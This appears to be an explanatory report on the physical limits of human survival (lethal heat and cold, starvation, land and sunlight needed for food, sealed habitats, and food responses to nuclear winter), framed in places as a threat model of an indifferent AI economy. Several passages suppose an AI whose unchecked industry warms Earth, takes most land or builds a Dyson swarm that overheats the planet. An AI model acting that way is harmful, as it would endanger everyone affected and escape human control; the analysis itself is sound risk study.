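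Sherwood and Huber estimated that small zones would cross the limit at about 7 °C of warming. At roughly 10 °C, the world would lose nearly half its habitable land, and at 11–12 °C the lethal zones would include the places where most people now live. They thought that burning all available fossil fuels could eventually warm the planet by 12 °C. An AI economy might get there sooner if its industry kept growing and nobody could stop it.

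Later work suggests that some places would first reach a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C with much less warming. According to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*, more complete climate models project this in occasional years around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia at 3–4 °C of warming. *The emergence of heat and humidity too severe for human tolerance* reports that some weather stations on subtropical coasts have already recorded it. Sherwood and Huber used data at six-hour intervals, which can miss short, local peaks.

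On the other hand, fewer people may die at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C than they assumed. Lu and Romps calculate that in a world 10 °C warmer than before industrialization, about 30% of people would experience a wet-bulb temperature above 35 °C at least once a year. More than 60% would experience conditions that push core body temperature above its healthy range, but less than 2% would experience conditions fatal to a healthy person in the shade. The estimated share of people in mortal danger therefore changes about fifteenfold depending on how the limit is defined.

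Heat alone would not come close to causing extinction under either set of figures. A place counts as lethal if it crosses the limit at the hottest time of year, so people might still be able to live there in the cooler months. Half the present habitable land would hold far more than 5,000 people, and much of the rest of the world would stay well below the limit. If the wet-bulb temperature in a highland area now peaks at 20 °C, and the 0.75 ratio holds there, it would take about 20 °C of global warming to bring the peak to 35 °C. The Arctic would have less margin than this suggests because it warms faster than the global average.

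Mammals lived through a climate of this kind in the Paleogene, which began 66 million years ago and was at times perhaps 10 °C warmer than now. Sherwood and Huber estimate that wet-bulb temperatures then typically peaked at 32–33 °C, with a maximum of perhaps 36 °C. But those mammals had much longer to adapt than people would have in an industrial expansion lasting decades.

### Cold

Without clothes, humans are suited to tropical climates. A naked person sitting in still air is comfortable only at about 28–32 °C. In colder air, blood vessels near the skin narrow to keep heat in, and then the muscles shiver. Shivering can raise heat production to several times the resting rate, but it exhausts people and uses energy they may not have the food to replace. Hypothermia begins when core body temperature falls below 35 °C, and the heart may stop below about 28 °C.

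Clothing greatly extends this range by slowing the loss of the heat the body produces. Physiologists measure insulation in "clo". A T-shirt and trousers provide about 0.4 clo, a business suit about 1 and heavy Arctic clothing about 4. By a rough calculation, each clo lets a resting person stay warm in air 6 or 7 °C colder. Someone sitting still in 4 clo can keep warm near freezing point. Walking briskly triples the heat they produce, so the same clothes are enough below −40 °C, although hands and faces could still freeze.

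Kearney and colleagues checked their model against measurements of five men who pedalled exercise bikes in the cold, sometimes in shorts and sometimes in heavy winter clothing. The men used more energy as the air got colder, but the increase was much smaller in winter clothing. Cold therefore makes people need more food, especially if they lack warm clothing.

Fire and shelter provide the rest of the warmth people need in extreme cold. Burning a kilogram of dry wood releases about as much heat as a resting body does in 40 hours, and a snow house can stay near 0 °C while the air outside is at −40 °C. Long before they had electricity, people lived by hunting and herding around Verkhoyansk, in Siberia, where January averages about −45 °C. But these methods require skill and materials. If Bangladesh or Nigeria suddenly became cold, hundreds of millions of people would have no winter clothes or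 heated homes, and many could die at temperatures that Siberians would consider mild.

### Hunger

The best evidence on prolonged hunger comes from an experiment run in 1944–45 by Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota. He wanted to learn how to feed starving Europeans after the war. His 36 volunteers were healthy young men who had refused military service. After three months on about 3,200 kilocalories a day, they spent six months on about 1,600, mostly from potatoes, turnips, bread and macaroni, while walking about 35 kilometres a week.

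The men lost about a quarter of their body weight, from an average of around 69 kilograms to 53. Their resting energy use fell by about 40%, partly because they had less tissue to maintain and partly because the remaining tissue used less energy. By the end, their weight had almost stopped falling. They were weak, depressed and obsessed with food, and they felt cold even in summer. None of them died, but they were young and lived in clean quarters with doctors watching them, largely protected from the infections that spread in a famine.

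People can live for weeks without food if they have water. The ten Irish republican prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 lasted between 46 and 73 days. This is consistent with the energy stored in body fat, since ten kilograms of fat hold roughly 77,000 kilocalories, enough for 55 days at 1,400 a day. Fatter people can last much longer. Angus Barbieri, a Scottish man who weighed 207 kilograms, fasted for 382 days in 1965–66 under medical supervision, taking vitamins and salts, and lost about 125 kilograms. Without water, most people die within about a week, and much sooner in the heat.

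A ration that keeps people alive may be too small for them to work. A 55-kilogram adult uses roughly 1,400 kilocalories a day at complete rest. Nutritionists multiply this by about 1.4 for a day spent mostly sitting and 1.75 for a day of moderate physical labour, which gives about 2,000 and 2,450 kilocalories. People can work on less for a while by using up their fat and muscle, as the men in Minnesota did. But 1,600 kilocalories would be a poor ration for anyone who had to build greenhouses or haul nets for months.

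Body fat gives people about two months to find new sources of food if they eat nothing, or half a year on the Minnesota diet. A loss of sunlight would cause cold as well as hunger, and body fat doesn't protect starving people much from cold, because they lose insulation and produce less heat.

### Why heat is harder to escape than cold

The human body can survive a larger fall in core temperature than a rise. A core temperature 6 °C above normal is almost always fatal, but Anna Bågenholm, a doctor who fell through the ice while skiing in Norway in 1999, recovered after hers fell to 13.7 °C, more than 23 °C below normal. Her survival was exceptional and depended on a modern hospital.

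Technology also helps more against cold than against heat. Anything that burns can warm a person, and blankets need no fuel. Shade, fans and wet cloths help in the heat, but they can't cool anyone below the wet-bulb temperature. For that, people need air conditioning or a cooler place to go.

Air conditioning would work while the power lasted. Sherwood and Huber doubted that it could protect most of humanity, since billions of people couldn't afford it, it wouldn't help outdoor workers or most livestock, and a power failure could kill everyone who relied on it. These objections are strong if the goal is to save most people but weaker if it is to prevent extinction. In a well-insulated shelter, a few hundred watts of electricity per person might be enough to remove body heat and cool the fresh air. At 300 watts each, 5,000 people would need 1.5 megawatts, about the average output of one large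 wind turbine. They would also need spare parts and no interference from the AI.

Cellars and caves are cool in summer because soil ten metres down stays close to the yearly average temperature. They would help in places with cold winters. In the humid tropics, that average is already about 27 °C, and the ground at that depth would follow any warming at the surface within a few years. Deeper shelters would be hotter, since rock temperature rises by about 25–30 °C per kilometre.

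High ground is a better refuge. In hot, humid air, the wet-bulb temperature falls by roughly 4 °C for each kilometre of height, so it might be about 12 °C lower on a plateau at 3,000 metres than at the coast. People live permanently at up to about 5,000 metres in the Andes. But people in the lowlands would have to reach high ground before the heat arrived, and the land there would have to produce enough food for them.

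For people without electricity, a colder planet mainly threatens the food supply, while a hotter one can kill them directly. A village with enough fuel, furs and stored food can survive a winter that kills every crop. But if the wet-bulb temperature there stays well above 35 °C for several days, the villagers have to go somewhere cooler to survive.

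## How little land, sunlight and matter does feeding humanity take?

Eight billion people need 0.8 terawatts of food energy, roughly one twenty-fifth of the 20 terawatts that the world's industry, homes and vehicles use today. Good farmland covering about 1.6% of the world's land could supply that food. An AI economy could therefore take most of the land and still leave enough for everyone's calories. But crops also need a suitable climate, which setting aside farmland would not preserve.

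### Sunlight

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of that, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Earth's share is about 174,000 terawatts. The planet reflects some 30% of this and absorbs the rest, about 122,000 terawatts. The energy in humanity's food equals about one part in 150,000 of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and one part in 480 trillion of the Sun's output.

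A good maize field turns only about 0.2% of the sunlight it receives into edible energy. Averaged over the year, it produces a little under 0.4 watts of edible energy per square metre, while sunlight at the ground in farming regions averages perhaps 180 watts per square metre. At that efficiency, feeding everyone takes around 380 terawatts of sunlight, or 0.3% of what Earth absorbs.

### Land

A kilogram of maize contains about 3,600 kilocalories, so a hectare that yields 8 tonnes a year produces 28.8 million kilocalories. A person who needs 2,100 a day needs about 767,000 a year, so the hectare feeds a little over 37 people, each from an area about the size of a tennis court. Eight billion people would need about 210 million hectares, roughly the area of Saudi Arabia.

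The world had about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland in 2023, according to *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. FAO puts all land outside Antarctica at about 13 billion hectares, slightly more than the ice-free area because it includes Greenland. So the maize would take up 13% of today's cropland and about 1.6% of ice-free land.

Eight tonnes a hectare is a good corn yield, though the US average is much higher. Brownfield Ag News reports a record US average of 186.5 bushels an acre, or 11.7 tonnes a hectare, for 2025. USDA's *Brazil Corn* (2025) estimates Brazil's yield at 5.83 tonnes a hectare.

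Without fertiliser, a yield of 2 tonnes is a reasonable assumption. That is a quarter of the 8-tonne yield, which matches the worst estimate for an industry-loss catastrophe, and slightly more than the roughly 1.6 tonnes that American farmers averaged before hybrid seed and synthetic fertiliser.

| Maize yield (tonnes per hectare) | People fed per hectare | Land for 8 billion people (million hectares) | Share of today's cropland | Land for 1 million people (km²) |
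|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.7 (US record) | 54.9 | 150 | 9% | 180 |
| 8 | 37.6 | 210 | 13% | 270 |
| 5.83 (Brazil) | 27.4 | 290 | 18% | 370 |
| 2 (no fertiliser) | 9.4 | 850 | 53% | 1,070 |

Even without fertiliser, about half of today's cropland would provide everyone's calories. A million people could live off a square of land 33 kilometres on a side, or 16 kilometres with fertiliser. At 8 tonnes a hectare, 5,000 people would need about 130 hectares, less than the average American farm.

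### Why farmers use so much more land

Farmers use 4,800 million hectares for crops and grazing, more than 20 times the 210 million in the calculation. About two-thirds of this is pasture, much of it too dry, steep or cold for crops. But the cropland alone produces far more food than people need. 3tres3's *Record global cereal production expected in 2025* (2025) gives FAO's forecast for that year's cereal harvest as 2,990 million tonnes. Shared equally, that would provide nearly 3,600 kilocalories per person per day, before counting any other food.

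People eat less than half of this grain directly. More than a third goes to animals, which turn little of it into meat. *Bios-3* (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997) cites figures for the share of feed energy that becomes meat: 2.3–2.9% for lamb and beef and 19% for turkey. American distillers turn a large part of the maize crop into fuel. Roughly a third of all food goes to waste, and crops such as coffee, cotton and lettuce take up land but provide few or no calories.

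Much of this is slack that people could use in an emergency by eating the grain themselves instead of feeding it to cattle. But they couldn't live on maize alone. Poor families in northern Italy and the American South who ate little else often died of pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of the vitamin niacin. Maize also provides no vitamin C or B12 and too little of some essential amino acids. Beans and green vegetables would fill most of these gaps, but they yield fewer calories per hectare, so a healthy diet would require more than 210 million hectares.

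### Matter

Salisbury and colleagues list what one person in a sealed habitat needs each day if nothing is recycled. The total is about 13 kilograms, mainly 0.9 kilograms of dry food, 1.3 of oxygen, 5.1 of drinking water and 5.7 of water for washing. With recycling, the habitat needed only 0.6 kilograms of new supplies per person, mostly plant nutrients and dried food.

Outdoor air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and eight billion people consume about 3.7 billion tonnes a year. If every plant died but people still had food, their breathing would take about 300,000 years to use up the oxygen. An industry that burned or bound oxygen on a huge scale could use it up sooner.

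Water is a tighter limit. A maize crop uses 500 to 800 millimetres of water in a season, or roughly 400 to 600 litres a day for each person it feeds. Most of this evaporates and falls again as rain, often somewhere else. Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable* reports that agriculture accounts for 72% of the fresh water people withdraw, and that 23% of cropland has irrigation equipment. Diverting a river upstream can ruin the irrigated fields that depend on it.

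### Why small shares can mislead

Suppose an AI economy fenced off 210 million hectares of the best farmland and built over everything else. The farmland's rain would still come from distant oceans, and winds would still bring in heat, dust and gases. If the industry warmed the planet by 10 °C, the farmland would warm too. To keep open fields at a temperature that suits crops, the industry would have to limit its activity everywhere.

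Shares of land or energy therefore leave out the industrial growth an AI would forgo to protect the climate, which could be its largest sacrifice in keeping people alive. While its industry was still mostly on Earth, this could mean giving up a large part of its growth. Redwood Research's estimate of under a billionth of the available resources may be about right for the energy and materials people would use. Whether an indifferent AI would give up even that much is a separate question.

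A million people need 8,000 times less land than eight billion, but their crops need the same air, rain and warmth, so what it takes to feed people shrinks much less than their number does. Smaller groups can, however, choose the best place left. After severe warming, a square of farmable land 33 kilometres on a side might still exist in the highlands or the far north, even if far too little remained for billions.

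The same problem arises far from Earth. Some writers expect an advanced AI to surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors. A footnote on the If Anyone Builds It page points out that even if the AI left a gap so that Earth still got its one part in 2.2 billion of the sunlight, infrared radiation from the collectors would cook the planet unless the AI carefully aimed it elsewhere.

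An AI that built a nearly complete swarm of solar collectors inside Earth's orbit could kill people even if it left a gap that let all of Earth's sunlight through. The swarm would have to radiate away almost all the energy it captured. By a rough calculation, about as much of this heat would reach Earth as sunlight does now, so Earth would receive about twice its present energy in total, enough to warm it by around 50 °C.

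### Growing food indoors

People could instead try to grow food in enclosures with their own climate. The best evidence comes from experiments on life support for space travel. In 1972, Soviet scientists in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, completed BIOS-3, an underground steel habitat of 315 cubic metres. It eventually had 63 square metres of crops, mostly wheat, under xenon lamps. The lamps drew about 400 kilowatts from a hydroelectric plant, and water from the Yenisei River carried away the heat.

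Crews of two or three people lived there for six months in 1972–73, four months in 1976–77 and five months in 1983–84, and stayed healthy. Plants, helped by algae in the first experiment, renewed almost all the crews' air. *Using a Closed Ecological System to Study Earth's Biosphere* (Nelson, Burgess and colleagues, 1993) puts the share of food grown inside at about half. The crews received dried meat from outside and stored most of their waste instead of using it to feed the crops.

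During the second experiment, levels of nickel, aluminium, chromium and lead in the plants and their nutrient solution rose 10- to 20-fold, mainly because metal leached out of the building materials. They never became harmful, and changes to the materials prevented the build-up in the third experiment. Salisbury and colleagues consider machinery the weakest part of such a system because it can't repair itself, as living things can by regrowing.

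They estimate that growing all of one person's food this way takes 56 square metres of crops and 8.5 kilowatts of light. That is about a fifth of the land in the maize calculation, but the light carries 85 times as much energy as the food. Modern LED lamps turn about 60% of their electricity into usable light, so each person would need around 14 kilowatts of electricity. Eight billion people would need over 110 terawatts, more than five times the world's present energy use. A million people would need 14 gigawatts, more than the average output of China's Three Gorges Dam, and 5,000 people would need about 70 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Food from microbes in tanks may take less.

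Older estimates of the power needed to grow algae were also high. Wheeler (2017), in *Agriculture for Space*, cites American studies in which the lamps used 10 to 100 kilowatts to produce one person's oxygen.

Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona, used sunlight instead of lamps. It covered 1.28 hectares and contained a small rainforest, an ocean and a farm. Eight people lived inside for two years from September 1991. *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* (Silverstone and Nelson, 1996) reports that 2,000 square metres of crops and animals provided about 80% of their food. The rest came from seed stock and from crops grown there before the doors closed, according to Biosphere Foundation's *BIO2 Scientific and Engineering Accomplishments 1991-1993* (2014).

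This is about 32 people per hectare, close to the figure for maize yielding 8 tonnes a hectare, though the crew used no chemical fertiliser and the building blocked more than half the light. They did this by recycling nutrients through the soil, harvesting three or four crops a year from each plot and growing a lot of sweet potato. Their grain yields were much lower, at 1.4 to 2.9 tonnes a hectare, similar to the yield assumed above for maize without fertiliser. They ate about 2,200 kilocalories a day, lost 10–20% of their body weight and spent about 45% of their time on farming and food. Biosphere 2 is therefore some evidence that a small group could live on a varied diet without using much more land than calculated for maize, if they had warmth all year and worked hard.

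But that warmth depended on machinery. Nelson and colleagues report that Biosphere 2 used an average of 800 kilowatts of electricity inside and 1,200 kilowatts for external support, a total of 2,000 kilowatts, or 250 per person. Much of this served the rainforest and the ocean, so a plain greenhouse would need less. Wheat needed temperatures below 29.5 °C to grow properly. The University of Arizona, which now owns Biosphere 2, warns that if the power failed on a sunny summer day, the heat could irreparably damage the ecosystems inside within 20 minutes.

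The air was harder to manage than the food. Dempster (2008), in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*, reports that oxygen fell from 20.9% to about 14.4% in 475 days. Microbes in the rich soil used oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. Some of the carbon dioxide the microbes gave off reacted with the concrete, so the plants couldn't turn it back into oxygen. The crew became short of breath, and the operators pumped in oxygen in January 1993.

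Such changes happen quickly in a small volume of air. In Biosphere 2, carbon dioxide stayed in the air for one to four days on average, compared with about three years in Earth's atmosphere. A brief imbalance between plants and microbes that would be undetectable outdoors could become dangerous inside Biosphere 2 within weeks.

Neither experiment shows that people could live in an enclosure indefinitely. The longer one lasted two years, and both relied on outside power and supplies. Dempster notes that nobody has tested whether closed systems can remain stable for decades, keep out disease or produce their own medicines and building materials. Survivors would also need to replace lamps, pumps and glass without factories to supply them.

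Unlike a crew in space, people on Earth could ventilate their greenhouses as long as the outside air was breathable, so they wouldn't have to balance the oxygen themselves. They could also bring in water and minerals. But they would still have to get rid of heat. Biosphere 2 does this partly with cooling towers, which evaporate water and can't cool it below the wet-bulb temperature of the outside air. Refrigeration takes more power in hotter, more humid air, so each greenhouse would need more power as the planet warmed.

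## Could people be fed on land if the sunlight failed?

If soot from a nuclear war darkened the sky for years, existing farms and food stores might feed only about 15% of people. With open trade, preparation and new sources of food, there could in principle be enough for everyone. Both estimates come from models of the same severe case, in which 150 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere.

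### The standard case

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues published the usual estimate of the famine in 2022. They imagined a week-long war in which 4,400 warheads hit cities in the United States, Russia, China and four other countries. The explosions kill 360 million people, and smoke from the burning cities rises above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out.

Xia's team used a climate model to calculate temperature, rain and sunlight for 15 years after the war. In the model, the air over today's farmland cooled by as much as 14.8 °C within two years. For comparison, the whole world was about 5 °C colder than now in the last ice age. The team put this weather into a crop model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and put the changes in the sea into a model of fisheries. They applied the average loss for the four crops to every other crop, cut livestock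 in line with the remaining grass and feed, and converted the results into calories for each country.

Crop production fell by around 90% in the third and fourth years. To estimate deaths, Xia's team assumed that countries stop trading food and use up their stores in the first year. Each country then gives a survival ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. By the end of the second year, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model have no food, even though people eat half the grain that would have gone to animals.

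Even with that grain, the food supply falls by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China, but by 65% in India. Australia does best because its wheat grows almost as well as before, or better.

The estimate leaves out killing frosts, extra ultraviolet light and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would make things worse. It also leaves out any switch to different crops or new foods, which would help, so it serves as a baseline for judging the responses.

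This baseline supports the claim that a large loss of sunlight would starve most people. But 1.4 billion people would still have food, about 270,000 times the forecasting tournament's 5,000-person threshold. A 15 °C cooling over farmland is also far from modest.

### Making existing food last

The quickest response is to eat stored food more slowly. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the world's stores of grain, sugar, oilseeds and vegetable oil in May could feed everyone for about 12 months, before any waste. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at around six months. How long the stores would last depends a lot on whether people can use the buffer that traders normally carry over from one harvest to the next. Both papers include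 authors from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies and promotes resilient foods.

Rationing can start within weeks, and it worked in Britain during the Second World War, when the poorest people ate better than they had before the war. But a nuclear winter lasts for years, so a government would have to hold back grain from hungry people in the first year to keep others alive in the third.

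Higher prices would also reduce waste. Shops, households and distributors now waste 24–29% of food after harvest, depending on the type. Rivers and colleagues use an estimate that waste falls by 64% each time prices double. They calculate that total waste would fall to 6–10% if prices tripled. Some food would still spoil because of poor storage and transport, which high prices can't quickly fix.

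The next step is to eat crops now used for feed and fuel. García Martínez and colleagues report that in a normal year, eating all these crops directly could give people about 70% more calories, enough for another four billion people. The maize that Americans turned into ethanol in 2022 could alone have fed about 600 million people.

These gains shrink when the harvest fails because there is less grain to redirect. In Xia's model, moving half of the animal feed to people raises the world's food supply in the second year only from 19% to 23% of normal. Redirection helps more if it starts while grain is still in storage, but farmers and fuel companies may have little reason to act that early. Rivers and colleagues assume that, without special laws, biofuel production from food crops stops after six months and the use of edible crops as feed stops after 12 months. American law makes early redirection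 harder by requiring a fixed volume of biofuel even after a poor harvest.

In some countries, redirection would determine whether there was enough food for everyone. García Martínez and colleagues cite a study which found that, in the 150-million-tonne case, Argentina couldn't feed its people if its meat and biofuel industries carried on as usual, but could feed almost four times its population if people ate the crops those industries use.

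Slaughtering animals saves their feed and provides meat, which people could dry, salt or can for the coldest years. But slaughterhouses already work near capacity, and Rivers and colleagues assume they could speed up by only about 10%. Farmers could reduce their herds more easily by stopping breeding. They would do best to keep dairy cows, because a kilogram of grass or straw yields about 400 kilocalories as milk and only 22 as beef. Milk from cows fed this way could meet roughly 8.5% of the world's calorie needs. Nobody knows how well modern Holsteins, bred on rich diets, would cope with years of wheat straw.

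### Moving crops towards the equator

The tropics would still have growing seasons. Manaus, in the Brazilian Amazon, averages about 27 °C. If it cooled by 12.5 °C, the average drop for tropical land in the second year, it would be about as warm as northern Europe in early summer. That is too cold for rice but suits potatoes, wheat, sugar beet and rapeseed.

Rivers and colleagues tested such a move with a separate crop model. They halved the area of maize, rice, soybeans and several other crops, and gave the land to four that cope better with cold. Potatoes went from 1.7% of food cropland to 14%, rapeseed from 2.5% to 7%, wheat from 17.5% to 20.7% and sugar beet from 0.5% to 1%. In the coldest year, this raised the world's harvest by about half, from 11% of normal to 17%, which is still disastrous. The model allows two months to prepare and eight to grow the first crop before the change takes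 effect.

A plant that grows well in cool weather may still die in a frost. Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023) report in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* that frost damages potato leaves just below freezing, spring cereals at −4 to −7 °C and winter wheat at −10 to −15 °C. After the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, frosts struck parts of the United States in June and August. In much of the tropics, however, climate models show no frost during the growing season even in the 150-million-tonne case.

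Wilson and colleagues also calculated that wheat and carrots were the combination of frost-resistant crops that could feed New Zealand from the least land. In the most severe case, with yields down 61%, the frost-resistant crops the country now grows would fall 71% short of its needs. New Zealand has enough land to make up the difference, but farmers would need to plant much more of these crops.

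Seed could limit how fast farmers make such changes. Potatoes are the worst case because they grow from other potatoes. Farmers now plant about 17 million hectares, at roughly two tonnes of tubers per hectare. By a rough calculation, the increase that Rivers and colleagues propose would need around 250 million tonnes of seed potatoes, two-thirds of a normal year's world harvest. Growers could build up to this in stages, since a tonne of seed may produce ten tonnes of potatoes in good conditions, but each stage takes a season, so ten months looks optimistic for potatoes.

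Other crops need far less seed, about 150 kilograms per hectare for wheat and a few kilograms for rapeseed. Farmers could plant some of the grain now stored for food. Highland farmers in the tropics already grow cold-tolerant crops and could supply seed and advice. But millions of lowland farmers would still have to grow unfamiliar plants in weather nobody has experienced.

Farmers could also plant more land. According to a study that García Martínez and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the world's forest stands on gentle slopes and consists of trees under 20 years old. People might double cropland in less than a year by clearing this forest. The main limit would be machinery, much of which is in northern countries where little would grow. Those countries could ship their idle machines south if trade continued.

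### Simple greenhouses

A greenhouse made of plastic sheeting over a wooden frame traps some of the sun's heat. Rivers and colleagues estimate that such greenhouses would be about 3.5 °C warmer than open fields in the tropics and raise yields by 44%.

They got this figure by assuming that yield rises in proportion to "growing degree days", a running total of how far each day's average temperature exceeds the minimum a crop needs. A day that averages 15 °C adds ten to the total for a crop with a minimum of 5 °C. The method doesn't account for light, and plastic covers block some of the little sunlight that remains. García Martínez and colleagues accept that in severe cases the covers might leave plants with too little light to grow properly.

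Scale is another problem. The world had about 1.3 million hectares of greenhouses growing food in 2019. Rivers and colleagues assume 190 million, and ALLFED earlier estimated that 250 million were technically possible within three years. Reaching 250 million would mean building more than five times the 2019 total every month. Factories would have to make far more plastic film, and builders would need vast amounts of timber. If all this worked, greenhouses might supply around 30% of the world's food after the first year. Cost could slow construction before material shortages do, because hungry people can't always pay for expensive food.

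### Sugar from wood

Wood consists largely of cellulose, a chain of glucose molecules that people can't digest. Factories can turn it into sugar by chipping the wood, treating it with heat and chemicals to loosen the fibres, and adding enzymes to split the cellulose. Paper mills already chip and treat wood, so engineers could convert them faster than they could build new factories.

Rivers and colleagues assume that companies start converting two-thirds of the world's paper mills two months after the war. They assume the remaining industrial effort goes into single-cell protein, which takes longer to produce in quantity. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Pham, García Martínez and colleagues (2022) expect that wood sugar could contribute substantially after about six months.

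This food matters most in cold countries. Canada or Russia might grow almost nothing on frozen ground, but both have forests and mills. Trees killed by the cold would still be usable, and the process needs no sunlight.

There would be enough wood to feed everyone on sugar made from it for years. If a third of the wood's dry weight became sugar, a person eating nothing else would need about 1.6 kilograms of dry wood a day. Eight billion people would need 4.7 billion tonnes a year, more than twice what foresters now cut. The trunks of the world's forests hold roughly 280 billion tonnes, which would last about 60 years if the wood didn't rot. Shortages of mills, enzymes and loggers would limit production long before a shortage of trees did.

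Pure sugar contains no protein, fat or vitamins, so it could supplement other foods but not replace them. The war might also destroy many of the mills, since the countries in Xia's list of targets include some of the largest paper producers.

### Fungi

Mushrooms can digest wood and grow in the dark with simple equipment. They have long been a popular suggestion for surviving without sunlight, but they provide very few calories. The world grew about 44 million tonnes in 2021, most of it water, which would have met around 0.2% of humanity's calorie needs.

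Mushrooms also waste most of the wood's energy. A grower might pick 300 grams of fresh mushrooms, or about 100 kilocalories, from each kilogram of dry logs over several years. A sugar factory could get about 1,300 kilocalories from the same wood. On these rough figures, mushrooms need 13 times as much wood per calorie. Indoor growers get much better yields from sterilised sawdust enriched with bran, but people could eat the bran directly.

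García Martínez and colleagues see mushrooms mainly as a source of vitamins and minerals. Mushrooms make vitamin D under ultraviolet light, and people would otherwise struggle to get it under a dark sky. A small group with plenty of dead trees but no factory to make sugar might also grow mushrooms for food, although it would have to fell and haul enormous amounts of wood.

Wood sugar could feed another fungus that makes better use of it. Mycoprotein, sold as a meat substitute under the name Quorn, is a mould that manufacturers grow in tanks on sugar, ammonia and minerals. A kilogram of sugar holds 4,000 kilocalories and yields at most about half a kilogram of dry mycoprotein, with around 1,700 kilocalories and over 200 grams of protein. The process loses more than half the energy, but the protein would meet about four adults' needs for a day. People could survive longer on sugar and mycoprotein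 than on sugar alone. But mycoprotein needs sterile tanks, pumped air and steady electricity, much as single-cell protein does.

### How many people would eat?

Rivers and colleagues combined most of these responses in one model. They left out fungi and new cropland, and added seaweed and single-cell protein from natural gas. They used estimates of crop, grass and fish losses from Xia's team and simulated food supplies month by month for ten years.

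The calculation is a linear optimisation, a standard method for finding the best use of limited supplies. Suppose that people in a country need D calories a month, harvest H(m) in month m and eat S(m) from their stores. The computer looks for the largest share z such that

H(m) + S(m) ≥ z × D in every month,

while the total of all the S(m) stays within what was in store at the start. In effect, it makes the hungriest month as good as possible. For example, suppose a country's harvest covers 20% of its needs for five years and it starts with enough stored food for 12 months. If people eat the stores in the first year, only 20% of needs are met after that. If they spread the stores over all 60 months, they can meet 40% throughout.

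The full model applies the same idea to meat, seaweed and other foods, and subtracts waste, feed and biofuel. The team ran it separately for each country to represent a world without food trade, and once for the whole world to represent open trade.

| Responses, each row adding to the one above | Needs met without food trade | Needs met with food trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste; biofuel and feed use end after 6 and 12 months | 29% | 52% |
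| Rationing of stored food | 37% | – |
| People come before animals and biofuel from the start | 51% | 69% |
| Cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses, wood sugar, seaweed and single-cell protein | 68% | 109% |

The percentages are the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month if everyone else got nothing. A result of 68% would leave about 2.6 billion of today's eight billion people without food. If everyone shared the food equally, each person would get about 1,430 kilocalories a day, which is barely enough for an adult at complete rest and less than the men in the Minnesota starvation experiment ate. The number of survivors would therefore depend on how societies shared the food as well as how much they had.

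Most of the improvement without trade comes from using ordinary food better. Saving, rationing and redirecting it raises the result by 36 percentage points, and the five new sources add 17. Each new source adds between two and six points on its own. Without rationing, the five together add only 11 points, because many people run out of food before the new supplies arrive. Nigeria, for example, has little food in store and a late harvest, so without imports a famine could begin there in the first six months, when the new foods would be of little use.

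Trade would help about as much as all the new foods together. If countries traded but produced none of these foods, they could meet 69% of food needs, almost the same share as if they produced all of them but stopped trading. Only doing both would feed everyone, with a margin of less than 200 kilocalories per person per day.

The 15% figure is close to the 19% that Xia's team found under similar assumptions. This is some evidence that neither team made a large arithmetic error, but both results depend on the same climate and crop losses. Rivers and colleagues call their percentages an upper limit on survival because their model leaves out fighting, migration, economic collapse and damage to factories and power grids.

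### Would the diet keep people healthy?

Rivers and colleagues counted only calories. Pham and colleagues checked whether people could also get enough protein, fat, vitamins and minerals. They divided the time after the disaster into three periods of three to nine months each, though the last could go on longer. For each period, they designed an optimistic and a pessimistic diet.

At first, people eat stored grain and meat and organs from slaughtered animals. As the stores run out, potatoes become the main food, with some milk and fish, and perhaps wood sugar and seaweed. In the third period, people also eat crops from greenhouses and the tropics, and possibly single-cell protein. The researchers adjusted the amounts to reach 2,100 kilocalories and compared each nutrient with official recommendations and with levels that would endanger health.

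The diets met most needs but could leave people short of vitamins D, E and K. These shortages might cause chronic illness, but the team found no deficiency that would necessarily kill people if governments had prepared and responded well. Potatoes provide vitamin C, organ meat is rich in vitamins A and B12, and factories could make some vitamins.

This shows only that a healthy diet is possible, not that people would get one. One family might have only potatoes and sugar for months while another had most of the meat. Pham and colleagues also assume that the stores last for three to six months, while the best results in Rivers's model depend on making them last for years. People on strict rations from the start would have a poorer diet in the first year than the one Pham's team designed.

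### Untested foods and closed borders

Nobody has deployed these foods at close to the necessary speed. In 2025, García Martínez and colleagues were still calling for basic tests of whether crops would grow as the models predict. They suggest raising plants in growth chambers with the light and temperature of a nuclear winter, or under mesh in cool, dry places. They also want to find out how quickly farmers can switch crops and builders can put up greenhouses. The most favourable results in Rivers's model assume that someone has already spent $30 million to $300 million on research, pilot plants and plans.

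The evidence also comes from a small group of people. David Denkenberger, a founder of ALLFED, is an author of all three ALLFED papers discussed here, so the papers are not independent checks on one another. But several of the responses are things people already do, such as eating maize and soybeans, growing potatoes in the tropical highlands and putting up plastic greenhouses. The main doubt is how quickly and widely these could be expanded, and even partial success would feed many people. If the new foods had only half their assumed effect in a world without trade, the result would be about 60% instead of 68%.

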